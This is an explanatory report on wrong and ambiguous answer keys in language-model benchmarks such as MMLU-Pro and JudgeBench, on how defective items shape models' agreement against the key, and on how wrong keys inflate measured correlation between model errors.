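# When AI models agree with each other against a benchmark's official answer

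## How answer keys are made, and what happens when models dispute one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with official answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model knows or can work out. A program compares the model's answers with the official ones and reports the share that match. Some official answers are wrong. So when several models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, either the official answer is wrong or the models have all made the same mistake. The program marks the models wrong in both cases, so no one can tell from the score which happened.

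### The hawk question

A reader who knows first-year calculus can check one such question. A hawk flying at a height of 180 metres drops its prey, which falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, where y is the height above the ground and x is the horizontal distance, both in metres. How long is the path from the drop to the ground?

The prey lands where y = 0, which is at x = 90. The slope of the curve at any point is −2x/45, so the length of the path is

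L = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx.

Substituting u = 2x/45 gives 22.5 × ∫₀⁴ √(1 + u²) du, which is 22.5 × (2√17 + ½ ln(4 + √17)), or 209.1 metres.

MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, offers ten answers to this question. Option F is 209.1 m, but the official answer is option B, 198.7 m. Option B can't be correct, because the straight line from the release point to the landing point is √(180² + 90²) ≈ 201.2 m long, and no curve between those points can be shorter.

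In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced the error through three collections of questions after a statistical comparison of stronger and weaker models' answers flagged it. The problem is Calculus 8.1.37 in SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, which gives the correct answer of 209.1 m. MMLU-Pro's makers converted it into a ten-option question, using a language model to write the wrong options, and in the conversion the official answer became 198.7.

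JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' work, took the hawk question from MMLU-Pro. It gives a model two replies to the same question and has it pick the better one. To make these pairs, JudgeBench sampled several replies to each question from GPT-4o, marked them against the official answer that came with it, and kept the questions that had both a "correct" and an "incorrect" reply. For the hawk question, the "correct" reply gives 198.7 and the "incorrect" one gives 202.7. Both set up the right integral and then state a number without working it out. A judge that does the calculation will find that both replies are wrong, but it is scored as right only if it prefers 198.7, which is further from the true value.

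Both benchmarks were checked before release. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that human experts verified the answers. Gemini-1.5-Pro then searched the options marked wrong for any that were right, and the experts reviewed what it found. Among the SciBench questions, this review caught 11 wrong answers and 15 correct options marked as wrong, but it missed the error in the hawk question. JudgeBench used GPT-4o-mini to mark each reply a second time. This catches cases where a program misread the format of a reply, but it takes the official answer as given.

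### Items, keys and panels

An *item* is one question in a benchmark, together with its answer options if it has any. The *answer key*, or just the key, is the benchmark's set of official answers. A *distractor* is an option that its author meant to be wrong. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a test suite from a Stanford research centre, includes a specimen from MMLU-Pro that asks for the characteristic of the ring 2Z, the even integers, and offers 0, 30, 3, 10, 12, 50, 2, 100, 20 and 5. The characteristic is the smallest positive number n such that adding any element to itself n times gives zero, or 0 if no such n exists. For the even integers none exists, so the answer is 0. The key has 0, and the other nine options are distractors. (The item opens with a sentence about the symmetric group S₁₀ that has no bearing on the question. Benchmark items are often like this.)

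*Accuracy* is the fraction of items on which a model's answer matches the key, so it measures correctness only to the extent that the key is correct. When the key is wrong, a model gets no credit for the correct answer but does get credit for a mistake that matches the key.

A *panel* is a set of models whose answers to the same items a researcher compares. Agreement against the key means that most or all of the models in a panel give the same answer and the key has a different one.

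Much of the evidence on such disputes comes from two related benchmarks, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) and MMLU-Pro. MMLU covers 57 subjects, with four options per item. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and a year later the leading models scored about the same. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to items that were unanswerable or had a wrong official answer, which limit the score even an excellent model can reach. They built MMLU-Pro as a harder successor, with 12,032 items in 14 disciplines, 83% of them with ten options. Of these items, 6,810 came from MMLU, 4,083 from a website of worked science problems, 598 from TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying a theorem, and 541 from SciBench.

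To remove easy items when building their benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 items that more than four of them answered correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the key, so when an easy item had a wrong key, models that gave the right answer were marked wrong and the item looked hard. The filter therefore removed easy items with sound keys but tended to keep those with wrong keys, leaving the later expert review to find them. That review found 350 wrong answers among the items from MMLU.

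### Where official answers come from

Many answer keys come from existing exams. Gema, Leang and colleagues report in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's items from free online sources, and that many errors were introduced in the copying. For some items, the source lists B as the answer and MMLU lists C. In college chemistry, some questions that ran over several lines were scrambled, so that part of the question became option A and the original option D was lost. Gema and colleagues found no reason why other chemistry keys contradict their source. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's items contain some kind of error. MMLU's creators documented little about how they assigned the answers, so it is often impossible to trace an error to its cause.

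Expert authors are a more careful source. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written by specialists, and an item enters its "Diamond" subset only if two other experts independently reach the author's answer. But few people can check the result. Land and Bikel had a model re-examine the keys of about 20,000 items from other benchmarks, but they treated GPQA's keys as correct because they could not judge the items without expertise in the subject. Some older language benchmarks instead relied on crowd workers, people who label items online for a small fee, and used the majority's label as the official answer.

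For programming tasks, the answer key can be a set of automatic tests, and a solution counts as correct if it passes them. The key is therefore only as reliable as the tests. Land and Bikel describe an item that asks for a JavaScript function returning two counts, one of even palindromes and one of odd palindromes. The officially correct solution passed the tests even though it ends by returning "(evenCount, oddCount)", which JavaScript evaluates to the second number alone. The officially incorrect solution returns both numbers.

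Language models now write parts of the key as well. For the items from the science website, GPT-4-Turbo extracted a short answer from each worked solution, and people then compared the two. The expert review still found 483 wrong answers among them. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the distractors that expanded items from four options to ten, and an added distractor can make a sound key ambiguous. MMLU asked for the most common way in which a virus kills a cell, and the keyed answer was "induces apoptosis via caspases", meaning that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruction. That was a defensible choice among the four original options. The expanded version adds an option in which the cell explodes through rapid replication. This loosely describes lysis, which textbooks name about as often as apoptosis, so the item no longer has a single right answer even though its key is unchanged.

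Models can also assign the official label themselves. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, which compares the quality of replies, two models judged each reply independently. The builders kept a reply only when the two models agreed, so the answer key consists of the models' shared judgments.

Some answer keys are copied from earlier benchmarks. The virus item passed from MMLU to MMLU-Pro and then to JudgeBench, which took its whole "knowledge" category from MMLU-Pro. Land and Bikel complain more generally that builders freeze a benchmark's labels at release and later builders copy them without rechecking. Correcting the original benchmark doesn't correct the copies unless someone updates them too, and a user of the third benchmark may not know that the first exists.

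### One record, two explanations

Write t for the true answer to an item, k for the answer in the key, and a for the answer that every model in a panel gives. The scoring program registers that a differs from k and marks every model wrong. This fits a = t, in which case the key is wrong and the models are right. It fits k = t equally well, and then the models share an error. (Messier cases exist too. In JudgeBench's version of the hawk item both replies are false, and in the virus item both answers are defensible.)

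The hawk item is an example of the first case. For the second, Wang and colleagues print an MMLU-Pro item that GPT-4o got wrong and the key has right. It asks for the focal length in water (refractive index 1.33) of a thin lens that has a refractive index of 1.53 and a focal length of 10 inches in air. The answer depends on the ratio of the two indices, and the calculation is 10 × 0.53 / (1.53/1.33 − 1) = 35.2 inches, which matches the key. GPT-4o used the difference between the indices instead, got 10 × 0.53 / 0.20 = 26.5, and chose the nearest option, 25.2. This is only one model's answer, but the mistake is easy to make, and any other model that made it and chose the nearest option would also pick 25.2. A panel of models that did this would have the same pattern of results as a panel that computed 209.1 metres for the hawk, because in both cases every model would be marked wrong and all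 would have chosen the same option.

Using more or better models is not enough to settle whether the key or the models are wrong. Land and Bikel, who used 114 models, acknowledge that on some items the weaker models answer almost at random while the stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, and that the models' answers alone cannot distinguish this from an error in the key. They treat the items their method flags as candidates for review and do not correct a key based on a flag alone.

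*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the public MMLU-Pro results of 37 models and found 160 items that every model missed. All 37 models chose the same option on one item, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. In six of these seven cases, the key was wrong or the item had more than one right answer. Bradley's source for this is a public thread about questionable items on the benchmark's code repository. Bradley calls the situation exceptional and holds that the official answer is correct and unique in most cases. Seven items is a small sample, and these are the ones on which the models agreed most. On the other 153, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would give, to nearly all of them.

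### Why the explanation matters

If the key is wrong, the models' scores are too low, and this matters more as scores rise. When GPT-4o led MMLU-Pro with 72.6%, Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 of its misses and attributed only 2% of them, two or three items, to errors in the key. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes of their own while the errors in the key remain, so those errors account for a growing share of the misses. On September 1, 2026, the best model on the *MMLU Pro* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that does its own evaluations, scored 92.38%, which means it missed roughly 900 items. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases because scores have levelled off near the top. The top two models are 0.79 points apart, or about 95 items, so their order could depend on which one happens to match the key more often where the key is wrong.

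If the models share an error, the score is fair, but the error is harder to catch by comparing models. People who cannot check a model's answer often take the majority answer from several models or have a second model review the first. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes. Bradley concludes that ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models so that their errors might cancel out, may help much less with language models than with other kinds of models.

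Answer keys made with the help of models can have the same weakness. Two model judges agreed on the labels in RewardBench 2's factuality items, and Gemini-1.5-Pro identified suspect distractors for MMLU-Pro's reviewers. If these models share an error with the models being tested, that error can enter the key. The panel and the key will then agree on the item, so no dispute will arise.

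## Kinds of defective item, and the pattern of answers each produces

An item is defective if no one can score it fairly. The obvious defect is a wrong key, but an item can also have two right answers, no right answer among its options, or a question too unclear to have a definite answer. Competent models answer differently depending on the defect, so a panel of them will agree on an answer other than the key's for some defective items but not for others.

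### Label errors in older test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted bad labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. In these sets the official answer is a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph. For each set, they had a model estimate the probability of every label for examples it had not been trained on. They used these probabilities to estimate how often the original annotators had chosen one label when another was correct. If they estimated that k examples were mislabeled, they flagged the k examples where the model's probability for the official label fell furthest below its probability for some other label.

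Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample in the two largest sets. They said whether they saw the official label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five backed the official label, Northcutt and colleagues counted it as an error. On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged examples, and the errors came to 3.3% of all labels. The 3.3% is a minimum, because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

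The workers' answers also show that the model's label is not always the right replacement for a bad one. In ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, they rejected 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels. In 1,428 of these cases, about half, a majority chose only the model's label. In 597 a majority said that both labels fitted, in 293 that neither did, and in 598 there was no majority.

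Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the whole ImageNet validation set, not only the suspicious images. The annotators judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, twice the share that Northcutt and colleagues had confirmed in the same set. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some of the increase in errors may come from revised class definitions, which change what counts as an error, and some comes from more thorough checking. For example, one photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder. The two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert, and the annotators confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

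### The MMLU re-annotation

Crowd workers can judge many photographs by eye, but checking the answer to an exam question often requires a textbook. To create the MMLU-Redux dataset, Gema and colleagues drew 100 items at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 5,700 of its 14,042 items, and 14 experts examined these by hand. The experts first searched for each question in a credible source and compared the source's answer with MMLU's, but did not have to accept either. If they could not find the question in such a source, they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Experts who were still unsure could mark the item as needing more expertise.

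The annotators followed a decision tree with four questions, and stopped at the first one that an item failed:

1. Is the question clear and complete? One econometrics item fails here because it refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in the item.
2. Are the options clear? Most failures here came from faulty copying, for example when one option became two.
3. Is exactly one option right? An item can fail because nothing is right, as may happen when someone cuts five options to four and drops the correct one. It can also fail because several are right. In one formal logic item the key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, though the two formulas are equivalent.
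4. Is the right option the one in the key? If not, the key is wrong.

Each item gets only one label, so an item with both an unclear question and a wrong key counts as unclear. The count of wrong keys may therefore be a little low.

Weighting each subject by its size, Gema and colleagues arrived at these estimates:

| Defect | Estimated share of all MMLU items | Virology items, out of 100 sampled |
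|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| No right option | 0.62% | 4 |
| Several right options | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 33 |
| Any defect | 6.49% | 57 |

Wrong keys make up a little over a fifth of the defects, or about 200 items across MMLU. Unclear questions are more common. Defect rates also vary widely between subjects. In the sample, virology and college chemistry account for 54 of the 107 wrong keys, while nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no defects. Many of the wrong virology keys belong to simple questions, such as choosing the description of a pandemic, which led Gema and colleagues to suspect that someone had copied the answers incorrectly from the source textbook.

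The 1.54% estimate for items with several right options is less reliable than it looks because it depends mostly on one subject. Professional law is by far the largest subject, with 1,534 items, and 11 of its 100 sampled items had more than one right answer. Scaled up to the whole subject, those 11 items account for more than three quarters of the estimate. MMLU's law questions are based on United States law, but this isn't always stated, and annotators who assumed it more or less often would have reached a different total.

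Three annotators labelled the same items in five of the subjects with many errors, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on who checked the items. Gema and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether an item was defective at all, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic, 0.95 in college chemistry, 0.71 in logical fallacies, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. In virology, where 57% of items were defective, a kappa of 0.67 means that two annotators agree on roughly 84 items in 100. The 57% could therefore change by several points with different experts, but it would still be very high.

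Models' scores in virology fit the annotators' findings. Ten leading models of the time scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on the whole subject, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the items that the annotators considered sound. Gema and colleagues also report large changes in the models' rankings, but defective items can't explain one of their main examples, in which GPT-4's score in human sexuality falls from 0.91 on all items to 0.43 on the sound ones. A model that misses about nine items in a hundred can't have missed 47 of the 83 sound ones. One possible cause of the drop is a fault in how a program read the model's answers.

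A much larger audit also found that unclear questions are the more common problem. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major issue, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The instructions accounted for 65% of the issues in mathematics and 69% in science. Most of the others concerned the evaluation, a category that includes wrong reference answers. These findings need more caution than an expert's because a model made them. In a trial on a benchmark of command-line tasks, 58% of the agent's findings matched faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently, although some of the unmatched findings were also real.

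### What a competent panel does with each defect

Suppose most models in a panel find the right answer whenever an item has exactly one right answer and lists it among the options. Their answers to a defective item then depend on the defect. Land and Bikel describe items that illustrate each kind of defect. Three come from GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Its distractors are wrong answers given by 60 open models.

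An item has a *wrong key* if exactly one option is right but the key gives a different one. In one GSM-MC item, Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game and Julie scores 4 fewer, which is 10. In the second game Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first, which is 4. Sasha's total is therefore 14 + 4 = 18, but the key is 14, which is the result of adding Julie's 10 to Sasha's 4. Because 18 is among the options, every model that does the sum correctly will choose it. If each model has a 95% chance of doing so, about 95% of the panel will agree on 18 and at most 5% will match the key. GSM-MC's way of choosing distractors makes this pattern more likely, since any model that answered 18 to the original question was marked wrong, which made 18 available as a distractor.

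The prediction fails if the models have learned the key. Some models did at least as well on the defective items in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that they may have memorised MMLU's answers. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong official label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. Volkov and colleagues' new ImageNet labels raised the scores of conventionally trained image classifiers by at most 1.2%, but those of general-purpose multimodal models by 5 to 6%. A likely reason is that the classifiers had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its errors. When a whole panel has learned a wrong key, the models agree with it, so comparing their answers with the key doesn't reveal the error.

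An item has *no right option* if every option is false. In one example, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 2 × 4 × 30 = 240, but the key is 150, which is (4 + 1) × 30, as if Nancy ate one apple a day. In GSM8K, where models write their own answers, this is an ordinary wrong key, and a competent panel will agree on 240. GSM-MC, the multiple-choice version, doesn't offer 240, so a model that has worked out the right number must take the nearest option, look for a reading of the question that fits one of the others, or guess. If the models do different things, their answers scatter. If they all take the nearest option, they agree on a false answer, which may be the key itself. A panel can therefore be right to reject an official answer and still agree on a wrong one, and changing the format of a question can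 turn near-unanimity into scatter without any change in the models.

An item has *several right options* if more than one is true or equally defensible. The official answer to the virus item in MMLU-Pro is apoptosis, but lysis, the bursting of the cell, is just as defensible. A competent panel should split between the two. Even a single model can give both answers. JudgeBench uses two GPT-4o replies for this item, and one picks apoptosis while the other picks lysis because it is the simpler and more commonly discussed mechanism. If 60% of a panel choose apoptosis and 40% choose lysis, the measured accuracy is 60%, although every model has given a defensible answer. The panel as a whole doesn't agree against the key, but a researcher who looks only at the answers marked wrong will see perfect agreement, because all of them are lysis.

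Models that agree on the answer can also split over which letter to give, when two options both state that answer. Land and Bikel reviewed 16 suspicious items from a multiple-choice version of MATH, a set of competition problems, and in every one two options gave the same answer in different notation. One item, on the polar coordinates of the point (−4, 0), lists (4, π) twice, and the two options differ only by a space in the underlying code.

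A *question is unclear* if its wording, or something missing from it, leaves the right answer open. In one item, James hires a carriage from 5 PM to 9 PM and gets one hour free, so he pays for three. The first paid hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105. If every later hour costs twice as much as the first, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75, which is the key. Land and Bikel consider doubling the more natural reading, and 107 of 134 models (80%) chose $105, including all the most capable reasoning models. (Their main analysis uses 114 models. The larger number may date from before they removed models whose answers were too similar.) The models agreed against the key, as they might have on the Sasha item, but Land and Bikel did not classify this key as wrong. Both answers are defensible, and the models' agreement shows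 which reading is more common.

Questions that are unclear because they lack necessary information tend not to produce such agreement. An MMLU item on public relations asks which of four qualities is *not* on a list of things to consider when choosing an opinion leader for a campaign. All four are common advice, so a reader would need the textbook behind the question to know which one its list leaves out. In both GPT-4o replies that JudgeBench uses, the model finds all four qualities relevant and then guesses. One guess matches the key and the other doesn't. No one reading of the question is more common than the rest, so a panel's answers should scatter.

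Even when the question is sound and the key is correct, models can also lose marks through a *grader error*, in which the scoring program or judge fails to recognise a correct answer. In one JudgeBench geometry puzzle, two replies both gave the correct answer, 4. The instructions asked for the answer in bold, and one reply ended with "bold 4". The model that checked the replies took "bold" to be the answer and marked the reply incorrect. If every model on a panel wrote its answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, they would all appear to have agreed on a wrong answer.

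### How defects arise and spread

Some defects come with the original question, and others appear when someone adapts it, as when Wang and colleagues expanded MMLU questions from four options to ten for MMLU-Pro. When they reviewed the items from MMLU, they found 1,953 correct options that the benchmark treated as wrong, more than five times the number of wrong official answers. That is about one for every three or four MMLU items in the finished benchmark. The reviewers deleted the ones they found, which is one reason some MMLU-Pro items have fewer than ten options, but they missed the one in the virus item.

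Adding options can create a defect or turn one kind into another. If an item has no right option and the expansion supplies one, the item now has a wrong key, and the panel's answers, which used to scatter, will converge. In the hawk item, the official answer became wrong during the conversion to ten options.

Defects also pass from one benchmark to the next, as the virus item did. The public relations item took the same route, from MMLU through MMLU-Pro to JudgeBench, with its four options unchanged. Gema and colleagues also found that errors from MMLU had survived MMLU-Pro's review. Borrowing can raise the share of defective items if the new benchmark's selection rule favors them. JudgeBench keeps only questions that GPT-4o sometimes answered "correctly" and sometimes "incorrectly", so it tends to collect questions with two right answers, where a model that knows the subject may pick either,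 and questions that leave the model guessing. Land and Bikel's method flagged 14% of the JudgeBench items taken from MMLU-Pro, compared with less than 1% of GSM-MC. They did not run it on MMLU-Pro, so it isn't clear how much of the 14% comes from JudgeBench's selection and how much was already in MMLU-Pro.

One error can also affect several items. RM-Bench, which tests models that rate replies, rewrites each reply in three styles and pairs the versions in different combinations, so a mistake in the original pair is repeated in the items made from it. An evaluator who counts these items as separate evidence will overstate how often the models and the key disagree.

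Volkov and colleagues explain that image benchmarks inherit errors in two ways. ImageNet-C and similar sets reuse ImageNet's photographs along with their labels. ImageNetV2 has new photographs, but it keeps the same classes and closely follows the original collection process, so overlapping or badly named classes cause the same problems again.

Translation can introduce defects into an item that is sound in English. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists examples from translated copies of MMLU and GSM8K. In a Slovenian version of an MMLU item, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical, so models that mean the same answer can choose different letters. In a Danish version of a GSM8K problem, a distance of 2 miles became 3 km. If the official answer depends on that distance and was not updated, models that read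 the Danish correctly will agree on a different number.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), raters judged less than 10% of a sample from the machine-translated Icelandic MMLU to be valid. The paper warns that the sample was small and that agreement among the raters was questionable, so the exact figure means little. Still, the result is a reason to check the translation before treating models' agreement against a translated item's key as evidence about the original answer.

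### How much agreement can reveal

Only some defects lead models to agree on an answer other than the official one. A wrong official answer normally does this when the right answer is among the options, and an ambiguous question can too. When an item has several right options, the models usually split among them. When it has no right option or is missing information, their answers may scatter.

The MMLU-Redux figures give a rough idea of how many defective items a search for agreement against the key would miss. Of about 910 defective items in MMLU, about 200 have wrong keys and about 350 have unclear questions. Nobody knows how many of the unclear questions have a more common reading that leads to a different answer from the key. Even if half of them did, and models agreed against every wrong key, the two groups would make up about 40% of the defective items. The search would miss most of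 the rest.

Some defects make models agree with the key instead. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes a clean-up of the Korean counterpart of MMLU and includes items whose question already states the official answer. A competent panel of models will score close to 100% on these items, and nothing in its answers will look suspicious.

More detailed information about the models' answers doesn't necessarily reveal flawed items. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs based on the probabilities that models assign to each option. Of 373 MMLU items that also appear in MMLU-Redux, the experts had marked 9 as flawed, and each warning sign picked out between 2 and 4 of those. Nine items are too few for a reliable rate, but each sign missed most of them.

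## Measuring agreement on wrong answers, and how wrong keys inflate it

When two models both miss an item, they may have given the same answer or different ones. To measure how far models share mistakes, researchers count how often these answers match. They use the answer key to identify mistakes, so where the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error.

### The both-wrong agreement rate

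The *both-wrong agreement rate* is how often two models give the same answer on the items they both get wrong according to the answer key. If they both miss 200 items and choose the same option on 120 of them, the rate is 60%. Items that either model gets right are excluded so that two good models don't look alike merely because both know most of the answers.

Some matches happen by chance. An item with k options has k − 1 that are wrong by the key. If one model has chosen one of these and the other chooses among them at random, they match with probability 1/(k − 1), which is 1/3 for four options and 1/9 for ten. With only two options, models that both miss the item always match, so the rate is useless for such items.

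Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models on two public leaderboards gave the same answer to items that both missed. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to the 14,042 four-option items of MMLU. The average pair agreed on 60% of the items that both missed, against 33% by chance. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 items, the same number as in MMLU-Pro, and most had ten options. The average pair there agreed on 42% of the items that both missed, against 13% by chance. Agreement exceeded chance for all the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs.

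Some pairs agree because the models are related. On HELM, two of Meta's Llama models, one with image input and one without, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of theirs, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. Wrong keys can't explain that figure, because both models missed the same 3,100 or so MMLU questions (about 22%), and Gema and colleagues' estimate implies only about 200 wrong keys.

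The rate also rises with accuracy. Kim and colleagues ran a regression on the HELM pairs that predicted the agreement rate from the two models' accuracies and whether they came from the same company. Their coefficients imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of joint misses. The rate is 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the gap between more and less accurate pairs is much smaller, at 45% and 39%. Sharing a base architecture adds about 8 points there, and sharing a company about 7.

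Models with a high both-wrong agreement rate can still disagree often. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models that scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro and found that pairs gave different answers on 16 to 38% of all items. These disagreements include items that only one model gets right. Suppose two models answer 1,000 items. Both get 600 right, each gets another 100 right that the other misses, and they give the same answer on 120 of the 200 they both miss. Each scores 70%, and they disagree on 100 + 100 + 80 = 280 items, or 28%, even though they agree on 60% of the items they both miss.

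### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that covers all items. It builds on an existing measure, error consistency, which records how often two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts what independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%. But error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, so two models that always give different wrong answers are rated perfectly consistent.

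Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares the answers themselves:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability that the two models give the same answer to an item, calculated from the probabilities that each assigns to the options. If a researcher has only the final answers, it is the share of items on which they match. The expected agreement is

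c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the keyed option, or their accuracies if only final answers are known. The first term covers chance agreement on the keyed answer, and the second covers chance agreement on one of the others. If items have different numbers of options, the average of 1/(k − 1) takes the place of the single fraction. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and a positive κ means that they agree more.

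For the two models that each score 70% and disagree on 28% of items, c_obs is 0.72. With four options, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, so κ is 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and a set of hard reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues had also found. The two findings are not fully independent, because both groups drew on the same leaderboard and many of the same items.

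### How wrong keys raise the measured rate

An example with invented numbers shows how much wrong keys can inflate measured agreement. A test has 1,000 four-option items. On 50 of them (5%), the key is wrong and the right answer is one of the other three options. Two models have the same true accuracy, a. Their mistakes are independent, and each mistake is equally likely to fall on any of the three false options. Their real agreement on mistakes, meaning how often they pick the same option when both are actually wrong, is therefore 1/3, whatever their accuracy.

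On the 950 sound items, both models are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and when both are wrong, they give the same answer a third of the time. At a = 0.95, both models are wrong on an average of 950 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.4 items and give the same wrong answer on about 0.8 items.

On the 50 items with wrong keys, a model matches the key only by choosing the false option it lists, which has probability (1 − a)/3. Both models therefore differ from the key with probability (1 − (1 − a)/3)². At a = 0.95 that is about 0.967, which gives 48.3 joint "misses". The models agree on a joint miss if both give the right answer, with probability a² = 0.9025, or if both choose the same one of the two remaining false options, which adds about 0.0006 and brings the total to 45.2 agreements.

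| Expected number of items | True accuracy 95% | True accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items that both models miss | 2.4 | 152.0 |
| Same answer on these | 0.8 | 50.7 |
| Wrong-key items that both "miss" | 48.3 | 37.6 |
| Same answer on these | 45.2 | 19.8 |
| Both-wrong agreement rate | 91% | 37% |

The measured rate is about 37% for the weaker pair and 91% for the stronger one, although neither pair tends to share mistakes. Between these two, the rate is 43% at a true accuracy of 70%, 55% at 80% and 78% at 90%. As models improve, joint misses on sound items fall with the square of the error rate, but good models are still marked wrong on nearly all the items with wrong keys, so wrong keys alone can make better models look more correlated.

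When a smaller share of keys is wrong, the effect still appears, but at higher accuracy. If 1.42% of keys are wrong, as Gema and colleagues estimate for MMLU, the rate is 35% at a true accuracy of 60%, 43% at 80% and 84% at 95%.

CAPA has the same weakness. Its observed agreement doesn't depend on the key, but its expected agreement does, because it is based on the models' accuracy against the key. A model that is right 95% of the time matches the key on only about 90% of these items. Expected agreement is therefore lower than the agreement two models of 95% accuracy show, and the excess counts as similarity. In the example, κ should be 0, but it is 0.03 for the 60% pair and 0.47 for the 95% pair.

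For two-option tasks, researchers often measure how strongly two models' errors correlate across items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) does this for model judges that pick the better of two replies. On RewardBench, a set of such pairs, it reports a mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. Adjusting for item difficulty, measured by how the open-weight judges did, left the 0.42 figure almost unchanged, and the paper does not establish the cause.

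Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern. If 5% of labels are wrong and two judges with independent mistakes are each right 95% of the time, their measured errors correlate at 0.45. If one of them is right only 70% of the time, the correlation falls to about 0.13. The difficulty adjustment might not catch this, since weaker judges make so many mistakes that wrong labels are hard to detect among them. The 5% is an assumption, but RewardBench's labels would need to be checked before anyone could conclude that the best judges share false beliefs.

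### What this means for the published rates

Kim and colleagues used the answer keys as given. They repeated the analysis with other measures of agreement but report no test for label errors. They acknowledge that some questions are harder than others, and that their rate treats all wrong answers alike even though some may be closer to correct, which would make accurate models more likely to choose them.

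Wrong keys can explain very little of the result on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because the models there were far less accurate than the two 95%-accurate models in the example. Most scored between about 35% and 60%. With ten options, 5% wrong keys and a true accuracy of 50%, two independent models would have a measured rate of 14%, instead of the 11% expected if every key were right. The observed average was 42%.

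The same applies to much of Goel and colleagues' data, since in that ten-option case wrong keys raise κ only from 0 to 0.03. They also tested whether question difficulty could explain the rise in similarity and found that harder questions made models only slightly more similar. This is at best indirect evidence about wrong keys, because items with wrong keys look hard but may be a small part of the hard items.

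Wrong keys matter more for the HELM models because these models were more accurate, with a median score in the 70s and the best in the 80s. The published averages allow a rough limit on the effect of wrong keys. An average pair of models gives the same answer on 69% of all items, and on 24% of the items that at least one of them misses. Let E be the share of items that at least one misses. On the remaining items, both models match the key and therefore agree, so (1 − E) + 0.24E = 0.69, which gives E ≈ 0.41. The pair therefore gives the same wrong answer on 0.24 × 0.41, or about 10% of items. These make up 60% of the items that both models miss, so both miss about 16% of MMLU, or 2,300 items.

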